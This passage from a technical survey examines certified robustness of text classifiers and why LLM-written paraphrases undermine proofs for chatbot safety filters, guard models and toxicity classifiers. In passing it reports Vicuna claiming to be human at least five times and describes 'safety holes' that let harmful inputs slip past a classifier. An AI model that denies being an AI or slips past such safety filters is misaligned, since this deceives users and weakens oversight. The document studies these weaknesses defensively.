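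One can also measure how often altered texts keep their meaning, rather than assume that they all do. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a tool with 68 ways of altering text for robustness tests, and uses a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to judge whether the alterations preserve meaning. The model judged that formatting and padding changes always did, and that word-level changes, such as typos, synonyms and dropped stop words, did in 74% of cases. If a set contained five word-level changes with independent errors, and every error changed the correct label, only 22% of inputs would have a set in which every text kept its label. This estimate is pessimistic, because a typo that confuses the judging model seldom changes the correct label.

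The judge can also be too lenient. One of the tool's published examples turns "What is the capital of France" into a question that begins "Why did the capital of France", and the judge rated the two as having the same meaning. Its scores averaged 67% for the intended alterations and 15% for alterations that deliberately change the content, so it does separate the two groups. But a proof about every member of a set needs more than a difference in averages, which is one reason for weaker certificates that allow exceptions. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) describes certificates that allow no exceptions as often infeasible without a serious loss of accuracy.

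## A verified text filter built from language-model rephrasings

Casadio and colleagues wanted to put a small, verified classifier in front of a chatbot to catch questions that the chatbot must not answer freely. One filter recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a robot, because proposed laws would require chatbots to admit they are not human. The other recognises medical questions. An LLM wrote part of each perturbation set, and two people checked a sample of its rephrasings, so readers can compare the LLM's error rate with the proofs built on its output.

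The classifier had to be small because the best verifiers could handle only tens of millions of parameters, and even BERT has about 110 million. Prompting a chatbot to do the filtering worked badly. When the researchers told Vicuna-13b, an open model, to give a fixed reply to robot and medical questions, its F1 score was 0.55 for robot questions and 0.64 for medical ones, and it claimed to be human at least five times.

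### From a question to a proof

The robot collection has 6,800 questions, half of them about identity. That half includes 680 ambiguous questions, which the researchers added to be on the safe side. The medical collection has 2,917 questions from Reddit, 1,417 of them medical. For each question that a filter should catch, the pipeline has five steps:

1. Programs make 11 rule-based edits. Some change a character ("Are you a robt?"), and others delete, repeat or reorder words, change a tense or add a "not". Vicuna adds up to five more versions in response to "Rephrase this sentence 5 times".
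2. An embedding model turns the question and its versions into points, each with 30 coordinates.
3. A program rotates the axes to follow the directions in which the points spread most, then draws the smallest box around them. Points along a diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) need a box of area 1 on the original axes, but on rotated axes the box shrinks almost to a line.
4. Training searches each box for the point that the classifier gets most wrong and teaches the classifier to label it correctly.
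5. Marabou, a complete verifier, tries to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

The researchers did not add "not" to the medical questions, because a negated query such as "no pain when straightening knee" may no longer be medical. In contrast, "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" is still about identity.

Users need a guarantee about sentences, but the proof covers points in the embedding space. Most points in a box correspond to no sentence, and nobody can run the embedding model backwards to list the sentences that do fall inside. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap, a term they also use for cases where the model puts unrelated sentences close together. A verified box may therefore contain hardly any new sentences, or sentences of the wrong class.

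Their early experiments show the first problem. The table gives the share of regions that ERAN, a faster but incomplete verifier, could verify for a classifier with ordinary training. It also gives the share of automatically reworded questions that fell inside those regions. The boxes in the third row enclose word-level edits for the robot questions and rewordings by an older generator, Polyjuice, for the medical questions.

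| Region | Robot: proved | Robot: rewordings inside | Medical: proved | Medical: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny cube around each question (0.005 each way) | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Larger cube around each question (0.05 each way) | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Box around each question's rewordings | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |
| One box for the whole class, trimmed to exclude the other | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |

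The tiny cubes are easy to verify but almost useless. The boxes have about the same volume as the larger cubes, or somewhat more, but they are easier to verify and contain at least as many rewordings. A region's shape therefore matters as well as its size, which is the study's main argument for building regions from rephrasings.

### How often the rephrasings changed the label

That argument depends on the rephrasings staying in the same class. *ANTONIO* (2023), which introduced the tool behind the pipeline, describes boxes around sentences that are "perturbed, and thus semantically similar". But perturbing a sentence can change its meaning. For example, Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which drops the question of whether the listener is human.

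Two annotators judged 290 pairs of original and reworded questions. For each pair, they marked the label as still correct, no longer correct, or "unsure". The table shows 95% intervals calculated from the sample sizes.

| Questions and edits | Pairs | Label wrong: annotator 1 | Label wrong: annotator 2 | Unsure: annotators 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, Vicuna | 50 | 20% (11–33%) | 24% (14–37%) | 2%, 6% |
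| Robot, rule-based | 110 | 0.9% (0.2–5%) | 4.5% (2–10%) | 11%, 10% |
| Medical, Vicuna | 50 | 4% (1–13%) | 0% (0–7%) | 8%, 26% |
| Medical, rule-based | 80 | 0% (0–5%) | 0% (0–5%) | 10%, 2.5% |

Vicuna changed the label of robot questions far more often than the rules did. The gap is too large to be due to sampling chance, but the error rate itself is much less certain. Meaning errors matter less for the medical filter because almost any rewording of a health question is still about health. When someone asked about headaches after eating too little, Vicuna added low blood sugar as the cause, but the question was still medical. Casadio and colleagues note that such an addition could matter if the filter also had to sort questions by risk, as the original labels did.

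The annotators often disagreed about which labels were wrong. Their agreement on labels was 0.29, where 1 is perfect, compared with moderate agreement on similarity of meaning. This may be partly due to the coding, in which 1 meant "yes", 2 meant "no" and 3 meant "unsure". If the agreement statistic treats these codes as quantities, "yes" is further from "unsure" than from "no". The researchers also consider the robot labels ambiguous. At least one annotator rejected between 24% and 44% of Vicuna's robot rephrasings, depending on how much the two annotators' objections overlapped.

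A rewording could be rated close in meaning to the original and still have the wrong label. One question ended "does that make you a computer or an actual human?", and its rewording ended "does that make it a machine or a person". Both annotators rated the two as close in meaning but judged the label wrong, because replacing "you" with "it" had turned a question about the addressee into one about computers in general.

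Each box needs all its members to be sound, so the errors accumulate as they do in any set of samples. At a 20% error rate, the chance that five independent rephrasings include at least one wrong one is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

The ends of the interval give shares of 45% and 87%. Adding the 11 rule-based edits at each annotator's own rates raises the estimate to about 70% for annotator 1 and 85% for annotator 2. The true share is probably lower, because Vicuna wrote its rephrasings of a question in a single reply, so its errors are likely to be concentrated in certain questions. Even so, a large share of the robot boxes very likely had a wrong sentence among the points that defined them.

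### What the similarity filter removed

To improve the sets, Casadio and colleagues dropped every rephrasing whose embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less with the original. They did this separately with three embedding models: S-BERT (22 million parameters) and two versions of S-GPT (1.3 and 2.7 billion). The filter kept 67%, 79% and 82% of Vicuna's robot rephrasings respectively, and 91% to 93% of its medical ones. With S-BERT it removed more rephrasings than the annotators had judged wrong, but nobody checked whether the ones it removed were the wrong ones.

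The filter may not catch changes in meaning. It passed more than 99% of the word-level edits to robot questions, dropping only 131 of 17,340 with S-BERT. If one edit in six added or removed a negation, as the method implies, at least 95% of the negated versions passed. Negation doesn't change this label, but the filter would presumably pass as many negated versions in tasks where it does. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) found raw cosine similarities of 0.68 to 0.71 both for claims that a sentence contains and for claims that it does not, so a cut-off of 0.6 would accept both. The filter also uses the same embedding as the classifier, so any wrong rephrasing that passes is close to the original in that embedding and hard for the classifier to distinguish from it.

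The researchers also calculated ROUGE-N, the share of words or word sequences that two texts have in common, before and after the cosine filter. They used it to describe the rephrasings, not to filter them. For robot questions with S-BERT, the share of three-word sequences in the rephrasings that also occurred in the original fell from 0.511 to 0.208 after filtering. They suggest that the filter may have removed rephrasings that copied a long stretch and then added invented content.

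The unfiltered figures look unreliable. A two-word sequence can match only if both of its words do, so the two-word share cannot exceed the one-word share, apart from rare cases with repeated words. But the unfiltered shares are 0.557 for two words and 0.500 for one. The filtered shares are in the expected order, at 0.342 for two words and 0.568 for one. The apparent change may therefore come largely from a difference in how the two sets of figures were calculated.

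### The fall in precision after training on the boxes

Precision is the share of flagged questions that the filter was right to flag, and recall is the share of questions it should flag that it does flag. A footnote in the study swaps the two formulas, but the text and results fit the usual definitions. The researchers say that higher recall means fewer missed questions, and they interpret precision below recall as a sign of more false alarms.

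Training on the boxes raised recall and lowered precision, as the results for unaltered test questions show.

| Questions | Embedding | Precision: ordinary training | Precision: trained on boxes | Precision: trained on filtered boxes | Recall: ordinary training | Recall: trained on boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | S-BERT | 95.7% | 85.0% | 85.1% | 91.3% | 98.6% |
| Robot | S-GPT 1.3B | 96.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% | 87.3% | 99.8% |
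| Robot | S-GPT 2.7B | 96.7% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 87.3% | 99.8% |
| Medical | S-BERT | 95.2% | 93.4% | 93.1% | 93.3% | 97.4% |
| Medical | S-GPT 1.3B | 91.9% | 84.4% | 84.5% | 88.1% | 96.3% |
| Medical | S-GPT 2.7B | 93.3% | 86.0% | 86.8% | 89.3% | 96.6% |

Assuming the test questions are split evenly between the classes, like the whole robot collection, the S-BERT filter flagged about 4% of the unrelated questions before this training and 17% after it. For the largest S-GPT model, the share rose from 3% to 66%, which would make a chatbot nearly unusable.

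Wrong rephrasings are a plausible cause of the drop in precision. Training on a box that contains "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" teaches the classifier to treat small talk as a question about identity. Precision also fell most on the robot questions, where Vicuna made the most label errors.

Wrong rephrasings cannot fully explain the loss of precision. The same unfiltered rephrasings lowered precision by 11 points with S-BERT and by 37 with the largest S-GPT model. The S-GPT boxes were 52 to 55 orders of magnitude larger in volume, so they covered far more space that might belong to other sentences. Only the class the filter was meant to catch had boxes, so training pushed the boundary outwards even where every rephrasing was sound. Removing a third of Vicuna's rephrasings with the S-BERT filter changed precision by 0.1 points, so either the wrong ones stayed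 in or they mattered little.

In an earlier experiment without LLM text, Casadio and colleagues trained on boxes around character or word edits alone, and accuracy on robot questions fell by about one point, from 93.6% to 92.4% or 92.5%. With Vicuna's rephrasings included, the precision and recall above imply an accuracy of about 90.6%, a fall of three points, though the comparison is rough. The extra loss could come from wrong labels or from the larger boxes that more varied wording produces. Separating these causes would take another run on rephrasings that people had checked.

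### What embedding error counts

To measure the embedding gap, the researchers defined the embedding error of a group of boxes as the share that contain at least one sentence of the wrong class. They reworded the sentences outside the class and counted the proved boxes that contained any of the results. The table gives the S-BERT results with Marabou as the verifier. The researchers tested the classifiers with ordinary training on the filtered boxes.

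| Questions and training | Boxes proved | Rewordings inside proved boxes | Proved boxes with a wrong-class sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, ordinary | 2.6% | 2.9% | 1 of 3,400 |
| Robot, boxes | 15.9% | 19.0% | 1 of 3,400 |
| Robot, filtered boxes | 21.9% | 21.7% | 3 of 3,400 |
| Medical, ordinary | 58.7% | 58.8% | 0 of 989 |
| Medical, boxes | 70.6% | 70.1% | 0 of 989 |
| Medical, filtered boxes | 73.5% | 70.6% | 0 of 989 |

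Casadio and colleagues conclude that embedding error exists but is less severe than one might fear, with a maximum rate of 0.09%. That rate is a share of all 3,400 boxes, although only proved boxes can count as errors. About 744 of the filtered boxes were proved, so the rate among them is 0.4%. The filter helped the verifier prove more boxes, but the number with embedding errors rose from one to three.

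The metric also misses the errors that Vicuna introduced, because its wrong-class sentences all come from questions that were outside the class to begin with. If Vicuna rephrases an identity question so that it no longer asks about identity, the result still counts as a correct member of the class. It lies inside the box because the box was drawn around it, and if that box is proved, it adds to the share of rewordings covered. In every row, that share is close to the share of boxes proved, as one would expect if a proved box contained mostly the sentences used to draw it.

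The embedding error also covers only boxes that pass verification. With a good classifier, contaminated boxes fail, so the error would be near zero no matter how many boxes were contaminated.

The study does not report how many of the 78% of robot boxes without a proof failed for this reason. Some may have failed only because the verifier was too weak or ran out of time. Four verifiers tested on the same medical classifier and boxes proved 29%, 57%, 82% and 88% of the boxes.

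Some of the few errors found come from the data. The robot collection labels "are robot you you a" as unrelated to identity because it is ungrammatical, yet a program that shuffles words could easily turn "are you a robot" into something similar. Another error is the pair about whether "you" or "it" is a machine, where the original is labelled as unrelated to identity although it asks about "you".

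### Why a wrong member is worse in a safe set

The harm from a wrong member depends on what the filter does with the text. Suppose a chatbot's filter must catch medical questions, and a box around "Can I take painkillers with wine?" also contains "Does this wine go with fish?" The proof then guarantees that the chatbot will refuse a harmless question about dinner, which is a nuisance but doesn't give anyone dangerous advice.

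Suppose a filter certifies questions as safe to pass on, and a box around "Does this wine go with fish?" also contains "Does this wine go with painkillers?" The proof would then guarantee that the dangerous question gets through. Casadio and colleagues therefore verify only the class that the filter must catch. The filter catches every question inside a proved box, so its only possible mistakes there are false alarms.

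This choice makes errors in the sets less harmful, within limits. People switch off a filter that raises enough false alarms, and the S-GPT results suggest they might soon do so. The choice also doesn't help with identity questions that fall outside every proved box, as most reworded robot questions did. For those, the user depends on the classifier's ordinary accuracy. The researchers suggest combining the proved boxes with the classifier's own answer. After training on the S-BERT boxes, the classifier caught about 95% of reworded robot questions.

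### Later work on verified filters

Casadio and colleagues published their study in the *European Journal of Applied Mathematics* in 2025. Their method supplied the first language benchmark for VNN-COMP, the annual contest for neural-network verifiers, in 2024. The results in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) still include a benchmark called safenlp 2024, which appears to be the same one. The contest tests whether verifiers quickly reach the right verdict on a box, so its results don't show whether the sets contain label errors.

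Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied the rotated boxes to larger models. Luca Arnaboldi worked on both studies. They trained BERT, GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to recognise toxic text, and drew boxes around the models' internal representations of 10,000 toxic texts instead of around rephrasings. They verified only the last step, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight wᵢ, adds the results to a constant b, and flags the text if the total is high enough. The lowest total in a box with limits lᵢ and uᵢ is

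Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b,

so checking one point settles the question exactly, without a verifier such as Marabou.

For all three models, every arrangement of boxes contained a point that the classifier would treat as harmless. Kezins and colleagues call these points safety holes. They acknowledge that nobody can turn such a point back into text, so a hole may not match any prompt that a person could write.

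Some holes may be places where the classifier is right. In a test on 100 harmless texts, at least 44% fell inside the single box for GPT-2, and a classifier that labelled them correctly would leave a hole in that box. Nearly all the harmless texts fell outside BERT's boxes, so this explanation is much less likely for BERT, although a hole could still lie in a region that contains no texts.

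## Ways to repair or weaken the guarantee

A researcher whose perturbation sets contain meaning errors can remove the errors, measure them, prove a weaker guarantee, or state the validity premise as an unproven assumption. Each choice changes what the result covers.

### Filtering the set

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) filters paraphrases before defining robustness for guard models, which estimate whether a chatbot's response is safe. An LLM reads the paraphrases of each response and keeps only those it judges to have the same meaning. A guard model is perfectly robust if it gives the original and every remaining paraphrase the same label, safe or unsafe.

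Filtering works with any generator and any verifier, and the result still covers every member of the set. It can also make proofs easier to find, as it did for Casadio and colleagues' robot questions. But the filter has to catch nearly every rewording that changes the label. For 95% of 20-member sets to contain no such rewording, the error rate after filtering must be 0.26%. If 15% of the raw rewordings change the label and the filter rejects 10% of the good ones, it must catch 98.7% of the bad ones to reach that rate.

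Filtering also reduces the variety of paraphrases, because most filters favour near-copies. A classifier is probably most likely to fail on the unusual paraphrases that filters reject, so filtering can raise certified accuracy without improving the classifier.

### Auditing a sample by hand

An audit leaves the set as it is and estimates its error rate. Suppose that people read n randomly chosen rewordings and find no label errors. If the true rate is ε, the chance of this is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the ε at which that chance falls to 5%:

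ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If 50 sampled paraphrases contain no meaning errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the generator's meaning-error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 error-free samples, since log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.1. If one of the samples contains an error, it takes 473.

The last column of the table gives the share of 20-member sets that would contain at least one error if ε were at its upper bound and errors were independent.

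| Clean samples | Upper bound on ε | Sets of 20 with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 70% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 1,169 | 0.26% | 5% |

An error bound that seems low for one paraphrase can therefore allow errors in most sets. Auditing whole sets avoids this problem and the independence assumption. If people read every member of 59 randomly chosen sets and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all sets are error-free, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. With 20 members per set, they would read 1,180 texts, about as many as in the last row.

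The calculation assumes that the auditors' verdicts are correct. Casadio and colleagues' two annotators read the same 50 rephrased medical questions, and one found no wrong labels while the other found two. These counts give upper bounds of 5.8% and 12.1%, respectively. (The 7% limit in the previous section comes from a slightly wider two-sided interval.) An audit's result also applies only to the generator, prompt and kind of text sampled. Even a perfect audit doesn't reveal which of the unread sets contain the remaining errors.

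### A bound for one random paraphrase

A weaker claim, about one random rewording, avoids the damage that errors do in large sets. Let Y be a rewording of x drawn from the generator, and let δ (delta) be the chance that the classifier changes its answer:

δ = P(f(Y) ≠ f(x)) and ε = P(c(Y) ≠ c(x)).

If f is right on x, then

P(f(Y) ≠ c(Y)) ≤ δ + ε.

If neither change happens, then f(Y) = f(x) = c(x) = c(Y), so f is right on Y. An error on Y therefore requires at least one of the two changes, and the probability that at least one happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

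If either the label or the answer changes, but not both, f is certainly wrong on Y, so its error rate is also at least |δ − ε|. A classifier that never changes its answer has δ = 0 and an error rate of exactly ε. The upper bound is pessimistic for classifiers that respond correctly to changed meanings. A perfect classifier changes its answer whenever the label changes, so δ = ε and the upper bound is 2ε, but its error rate is zero.

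In practice ε is usually an average over many inputs, some of which f gets wrong, so the bound needs a third term for f's error rate on the original inputs. If f is wrong on 5% of the originals and changes its answer on 3% of rewordings, and the generator changes the correct label in 1% of rewordings, then f's error rate on a random rewording of a random input is at most 9%.

Estimating ε requires human readers, but a program can estimate δ by running the classifier. If none of about 3,000 rewordings changes the answer, δ is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The guarantee no longer depends on the number of paraphrases per input, and rare generator errors weaken it only slightly.

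The bound does not protect against someone who searches for a bad rewording. If 1% of random rewordings cause an error, a person who tries 100 independent ones has a 63% chance of finding at least one error. The bound also describes the generator's wording, which may differ from that of real users.

### Certifying a majority vote

Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier f with a vote. A program makes many randomly edited copies of the input, runs f on each and returns the most common answer. If two inputs often lead to the same edited text, their vote shares must be similar, so a large enough majority for one input guarantees the same answer for the other. The method treats f as a black box, so it can provide certificates for models too large for most verifiers.

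*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses this method for synonyms, with two lists for each word. The synonym list defines which texts the certificate covers and contains words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original. The random edits come from the substitution list, which contains up to 100 words connected to the original by chains of synonyms.

Suppose that an attacker replaces two words with synonyms. For one word, the substitution lists of the old and new versions share 90% of their entries, and for the other they share 80%. The random edits of the two texts can then be matched so that they are identical 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time. No vote share can differ by more than the remaining 28 percentage points, written q = 0.28. If the winning answer has share p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the answer cannot change when

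p₁ − p₂ > 2q.

With an 85% to 15% vote, the margin of 0.70 exceeds 0.56, so the certificate holds. The real calculation multiplies the smallest overlaps for every word that the attacker can change. It also allows for sampling error, which adds 0.046 to the required margin with 5,000 random edits, two classes and a 1% chance of a wrong certificate.

On film reviews from IMDB, a smoothed BERT had a certified accuracy of 87.35%. Ordinary BERT was right on 91% of unaltered reviews and 20.1% of attacked ones. Certified accuracy depends on the size of the substitution lists. For a smaller network, it was 65.6% with lists of up to 20 words, 81.2% with 100 and 65.1% with 1,000. Short lists left too little overlap between texts, and long ones destroyed too much of the meaning.

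When a group of linked synonyms has no more than 100 words, every word in it has the same substitution list. The vote is then the same whichever of these words appears in the text, which is a problem if one of them is not really a synonym. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the 30 nearest neighbours of words in the kind of embedding that SAFER uses. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, and 27 were unrelated to the word in WordNet, a dictionary database. SAFER's similarity threshold should exclude many of these neighbours, so these figures are not error rates for its lists, but they do show that nearness in the embedding is weak evidence of synonymy.

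### What generator errors do to a vote

Suppose that a paraphrase generator supplies the random edits and that f is always right. It gives a rewording Z the original's label exactly when Z still has that label, so the winning share is

P(f(Z) = c(x)) = P(c(Z) = c(x)) = 1 − ε.

If a share ε of the random rewordings lose the original's label, f can give that label to at most 1 − ε of them without mislabeling any. With two classes, the margin is then at most 1 − 2ε, and a certificate requires q < 0.5 − ε. The earlier example with q = 0.28 still has a certificate at ε = 15%, but not at 25%. Errors in the random edits therefore shrink the certificate gradually, whereas a proof about every member is affected much more. At ε = 15%, only 3.9% of inputs have a set of 20 samples with no meaning errors.

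Errors in the set of texts that the certificate covers still break the validity premise, however good the random edits are.

Paraphrase generators are also difficult to use in practice because the proof needs a limit on how far the generator's outputs for x can differ from its outputs for a neighbouring text, which is hard to calculate for a neural model. Most methods therefore begin with a simple random operation, such as deleting or hiding words.

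### Deleting words at random

If a program deletes each word with probability p and an attacker has changed r words, all the changed words disappear with probability pʳ. The remaining text is then the same as it would have been for the original, so no vote share can shift by more than 1 − pʳ. With p = 0.9 and r = 3, the limit is 27 percentage points. But this deletion rate leaves an average of only 1.5 words from the 15-word running example, "At least 12 of the 40 patients did not respond to amoxicillin within six weeks."

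Longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and remain recognisable. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (*AdaptDel*, 2025) therefore raise the deletion rate with length, so that about the same number of words survives in every text above a certain length. They prove a more general bound that allows the rate to vary. The certificate covers every text within a given number of deletions, insertions and substitutions, with a chosen level of confidence. They tested the method on a RoBERTa classifier, using 1,000 random versions of the text for each prediction and 4,000 for each certificate. On four collections of reviews, emails and news, the average number of certified edits rose by more than 50% over earlier methods, while accuracy fell by at most two points. The median number of texts covered rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude.

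These larger regions also contain more texts whose meaning has changed. A region that allows one edit includes the running example without its "not". If the task is to recognise treatment failure, any certificate for that region guarantees a wrong answer on one of the two texts. An accurate paraphrase that restructures the sentence takes many edits, so it probably falls outside the region. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is "still a syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

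### Filling the gaps with a language model

*Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) and *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) hide random words and prompt the language model to fill the gaps before it classifies the text. The second paper's prompt asks for a fluent sentence that preserves the meaning. The model classifies restored sentences more easily than sentences with gaps, so the majority is larger and the certificate covers more changed words.

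The model can't preserve the meaning of masked words because it can't see them. If "not" or "amoxicillin" is masked, the model may fill in a different word. The 2024 paper finds that when many words are masked, removing them works much better than filling the gaps. Wrong fillings reduce the majority but do not invalidate the certificate, because the model sees only the masked text. If every changed word is masked, the original and the changed text have the same gaps and the same fillings.

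The covered texts can still have different correct labels. Suppose a program randomly keeps 3 of the running example's 15 words and hides the rest. If "not" is replaced with "indeed", the changed word is hidden 80% of the time, so the vote shares of the two sentences differ by at most 20 percentage points. If treatment failure gets more than 70% of the votes for the source, it also gets more than half of the votes for "did indeed respond". The certificate is then sound, but it guarantees the wrong label for the second sentence.

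Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) object in *CluCERT* that nobody checks the words a language model fills in. Their method uses a language model to reduce the input to its most important words, replaces some of those with synonyms, embeds the resulting sentences and counts votes only from the largest cluster. With ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier, the average certificate covered 1.58 changed words on short film-review sentences, compared with 1.38 for self-denoising and 1.24 for masking without filling. Sampling was also about 6.8 times faster than with self-denoising.

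The reported certificates are weaker than these numbers suggest, because they depend on unproved steps:

- The limit on how far the vote can shift includes a factor γ (gamma), defined by the worst case. Wang and colleagues replace it with the winning vote share, assuming that the classifier's answer is roughly independent of whether the changed words are visible. An attacker would choose words for which this is false. If the winning share is 80% and the changed words are visible 35% of the time, the approximation leaves 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.35 = 52%, enough for a certificate. With the safe value γ = 1, only 45% remains.
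- The proof requires the replacement words to depend only on the masked sentence. But a program needs the hidden word to look up its synonyms, and the paper's own example fills the gaps with substitutes for the original words. In that case, hiding a changed word does not make the two texts identical.
- The shift limit applies to all the random versions, while the vote counts only those in the largest cluster. A changed input may produce a different largest cluster.

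CluCERT may still be a useful defence, because two standard attacks succeeded less often against it in tests than against the other methods compared. Those tests, however, don't support the claim that its robustness is proven.

### Stating the premise and adding a second family

A researcher can also state the premise as an explicit, unproved assumption. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, does this in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs and can list every assumption behind them. One of these assumptions, ParaphraseOracle, is that the paraphrases preserve the meaning of the source and that a second family of edits changes it. He states that neither mathematics nor cryptography can remove this assumption. Anyone who relies on the certificate should therefore ask for evidence about the paraphraser, updated every quarter and whenever the paraphraser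 changes.

The certificate concerns search by embedding, not classification. Let E(x) be the embedding of a query, d the embedding of a document, and R the largest distance between E(x) and the embedding of any listed paraphrase. All the embeddings have length 1, so for each paraphrase x′

|E(x) · d − E(x′) · d| ≤ ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ R.

If the query's similarity to a document exceeds the search threshold by more than R, every listed paraphrase will also find that document. An embedding model that gives every text the same vector would satisfy this guarantee with R = 0. Koomullil therefore adds a separate condition that every listed meaning-changing edit must lie further from the query than every listed paraphrase. This condition tests whether the model distinguishes changes of meaning from changes of wording, and the theorem holds without it.

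To measure how often the condition holds, he had GPT-5 write 25 paraphrases and 15 meaning-changing edits for each of 209 short questions. Three other language models checked them and agreed closely. The table gives the share of texts that met the condition in this test and in a second test on 64 passages with a median length of about 110 tokens.

| Embedding model | Short questions | Long passages |
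|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 29.7% | 100% |
| MPNet (open) | 19.6% | 98.4% |

Koomullil reports that the OpenAI model missed the 80% target he had set for short questions. He blames the embeddings of short questions, which tend to reflect surface wording, a bias that also weakens cosine filters. The condition held for 97% of the questions when the paraphrases changed only details such as spacing and capitals and the meaning-changing edits swapped a name. It held for 45% when the paraphrases were free and the meaning-changing edits altered a single attribute, such as a date.

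The result for long passages is harder to explain. The median gap between the two squared distances was 0.39 for the OpenAI model, so in a typical passage even the closest meaning-changing edit had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 or less with the source. Changing one date in a 110-token passage would normally move an embedding much less than that, so GPT-5's edits may have changed more than one detail. Koomullil is the sole author, works at Ascendr, Inc., and ran his own tests, so they need independent replication, preferably with human judges.

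Meeting the condition also did not make search results stable. With the OpenAI model, every passage met the condition, but the ten highest-ranked results still changed for 63% of the paraphrases of long passages. The distance bound poorly predicted which paraphrases would cause a change, with an F1 of about 0.15.

The same idea applies to classifiers. The second family should contain edits that change the correct label, and the classifier must change its answer on them. This catches a classifier that has learned to ignore negation, including the one in the earlier two-number example that labelled the rewording without "not" as a treatment failure. Chen and colleagues trained for both aims with a penalty

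α · d(x, s) + β · max(0, m − d(x, a)),

where d is the distance between two texts inside the model, s is a version of x with synonyms and a is a version with an antonym. The penalty is small when s is close to x and a is at least m away. Compared with SAFER, this training made antonym attacks succeed less often and synonym attacks more often, as the BERT results showed earlier. It does not produce proofs. A second family also tests only the changes that someone thought to include, and it leaves the premise about the first family unproved.

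### Small sets of hand-checked rules

All these responses keep automatically generated edits. The alternative is to write a few rules, check them by hand, and certify the classifier on every text they produce. If a text has ten places where the rules allow two options that preserve the meaning, they produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. A program can run the classifier on all of them, and a person needs to check only the ten substitutions and whether they interfere with one another.

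The rules still need conditions. "At least" can become "no fewer than" before a number, as in the running example, but not in "At least the patient recovered". Taking synonyms straight from a dictionary skips the check for whether they fit the context. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 replacements from an attack that uses WordNet and found that only 20.2% matched the sense of the original word. "Urge" is listed as a synonym of "recommend", but it cannot replace "recommend" in "I highly recommend it".

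Hand-checked rules cover far fewer rewordings than a language model can produce. They would not turn the running example into "No more than 28 of the 40 patients responded" unless someone had written a rule for that arithmetic. Their advantage is that a sceptical reader can inspect every rule the premise rests on and point to a faulty one. Koomullil's results also favour narrow edits, since spacing changes and synonyms met his condition more often than free paraphrases did. Casadio and colleagues' rules seldom changed a label, although their character errors and shuffled words were not paraphrases in the ordinary sense.

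### Who would still call the result a certificate

People who agree on the mathematics can disagree about what counts as a "certificate". Some require a proof about every member of a set, while others accept a stated chance of error. Some also want evidence that the guaranteed answer is correct.

| Result | What it establishes | What remains to be trusted | Who would call it a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
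| Proof on a filtered set | One answer on every text that passed | The filter | Anyone who separates the proof from the premise |
| Hand audit | An upper bound on ε | The auditors and the sample | Hardly anyone, since it does not test the classifier |
| Bound for a random paraphrase | An upper bound on the error rate | The audit, and that users write like the generator | Those who accept guarantees with exceptions |
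| Majority vote | One answer within a stated range of edits, with high confidence | That the edits keep the label | Most researchers who work on smoothing |
| Stated premise and second family | A theorem that depends on a named assumption | The assumption | Koomullil, and others who accept conditional proofs |
| Proof on hand-checked rules | One answer on every text the rules produce | The rules, which anyone can read | Nearly everyone, for a small set |

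Ye and colleagues call a model certified at an input only if it gives the true label to every text in the set. But their procedure checks the true label only for the original text and assumes the others share it. Koomullil claims only that his certificates show a calculation meets its specification, not that they establish anything about the outside world.
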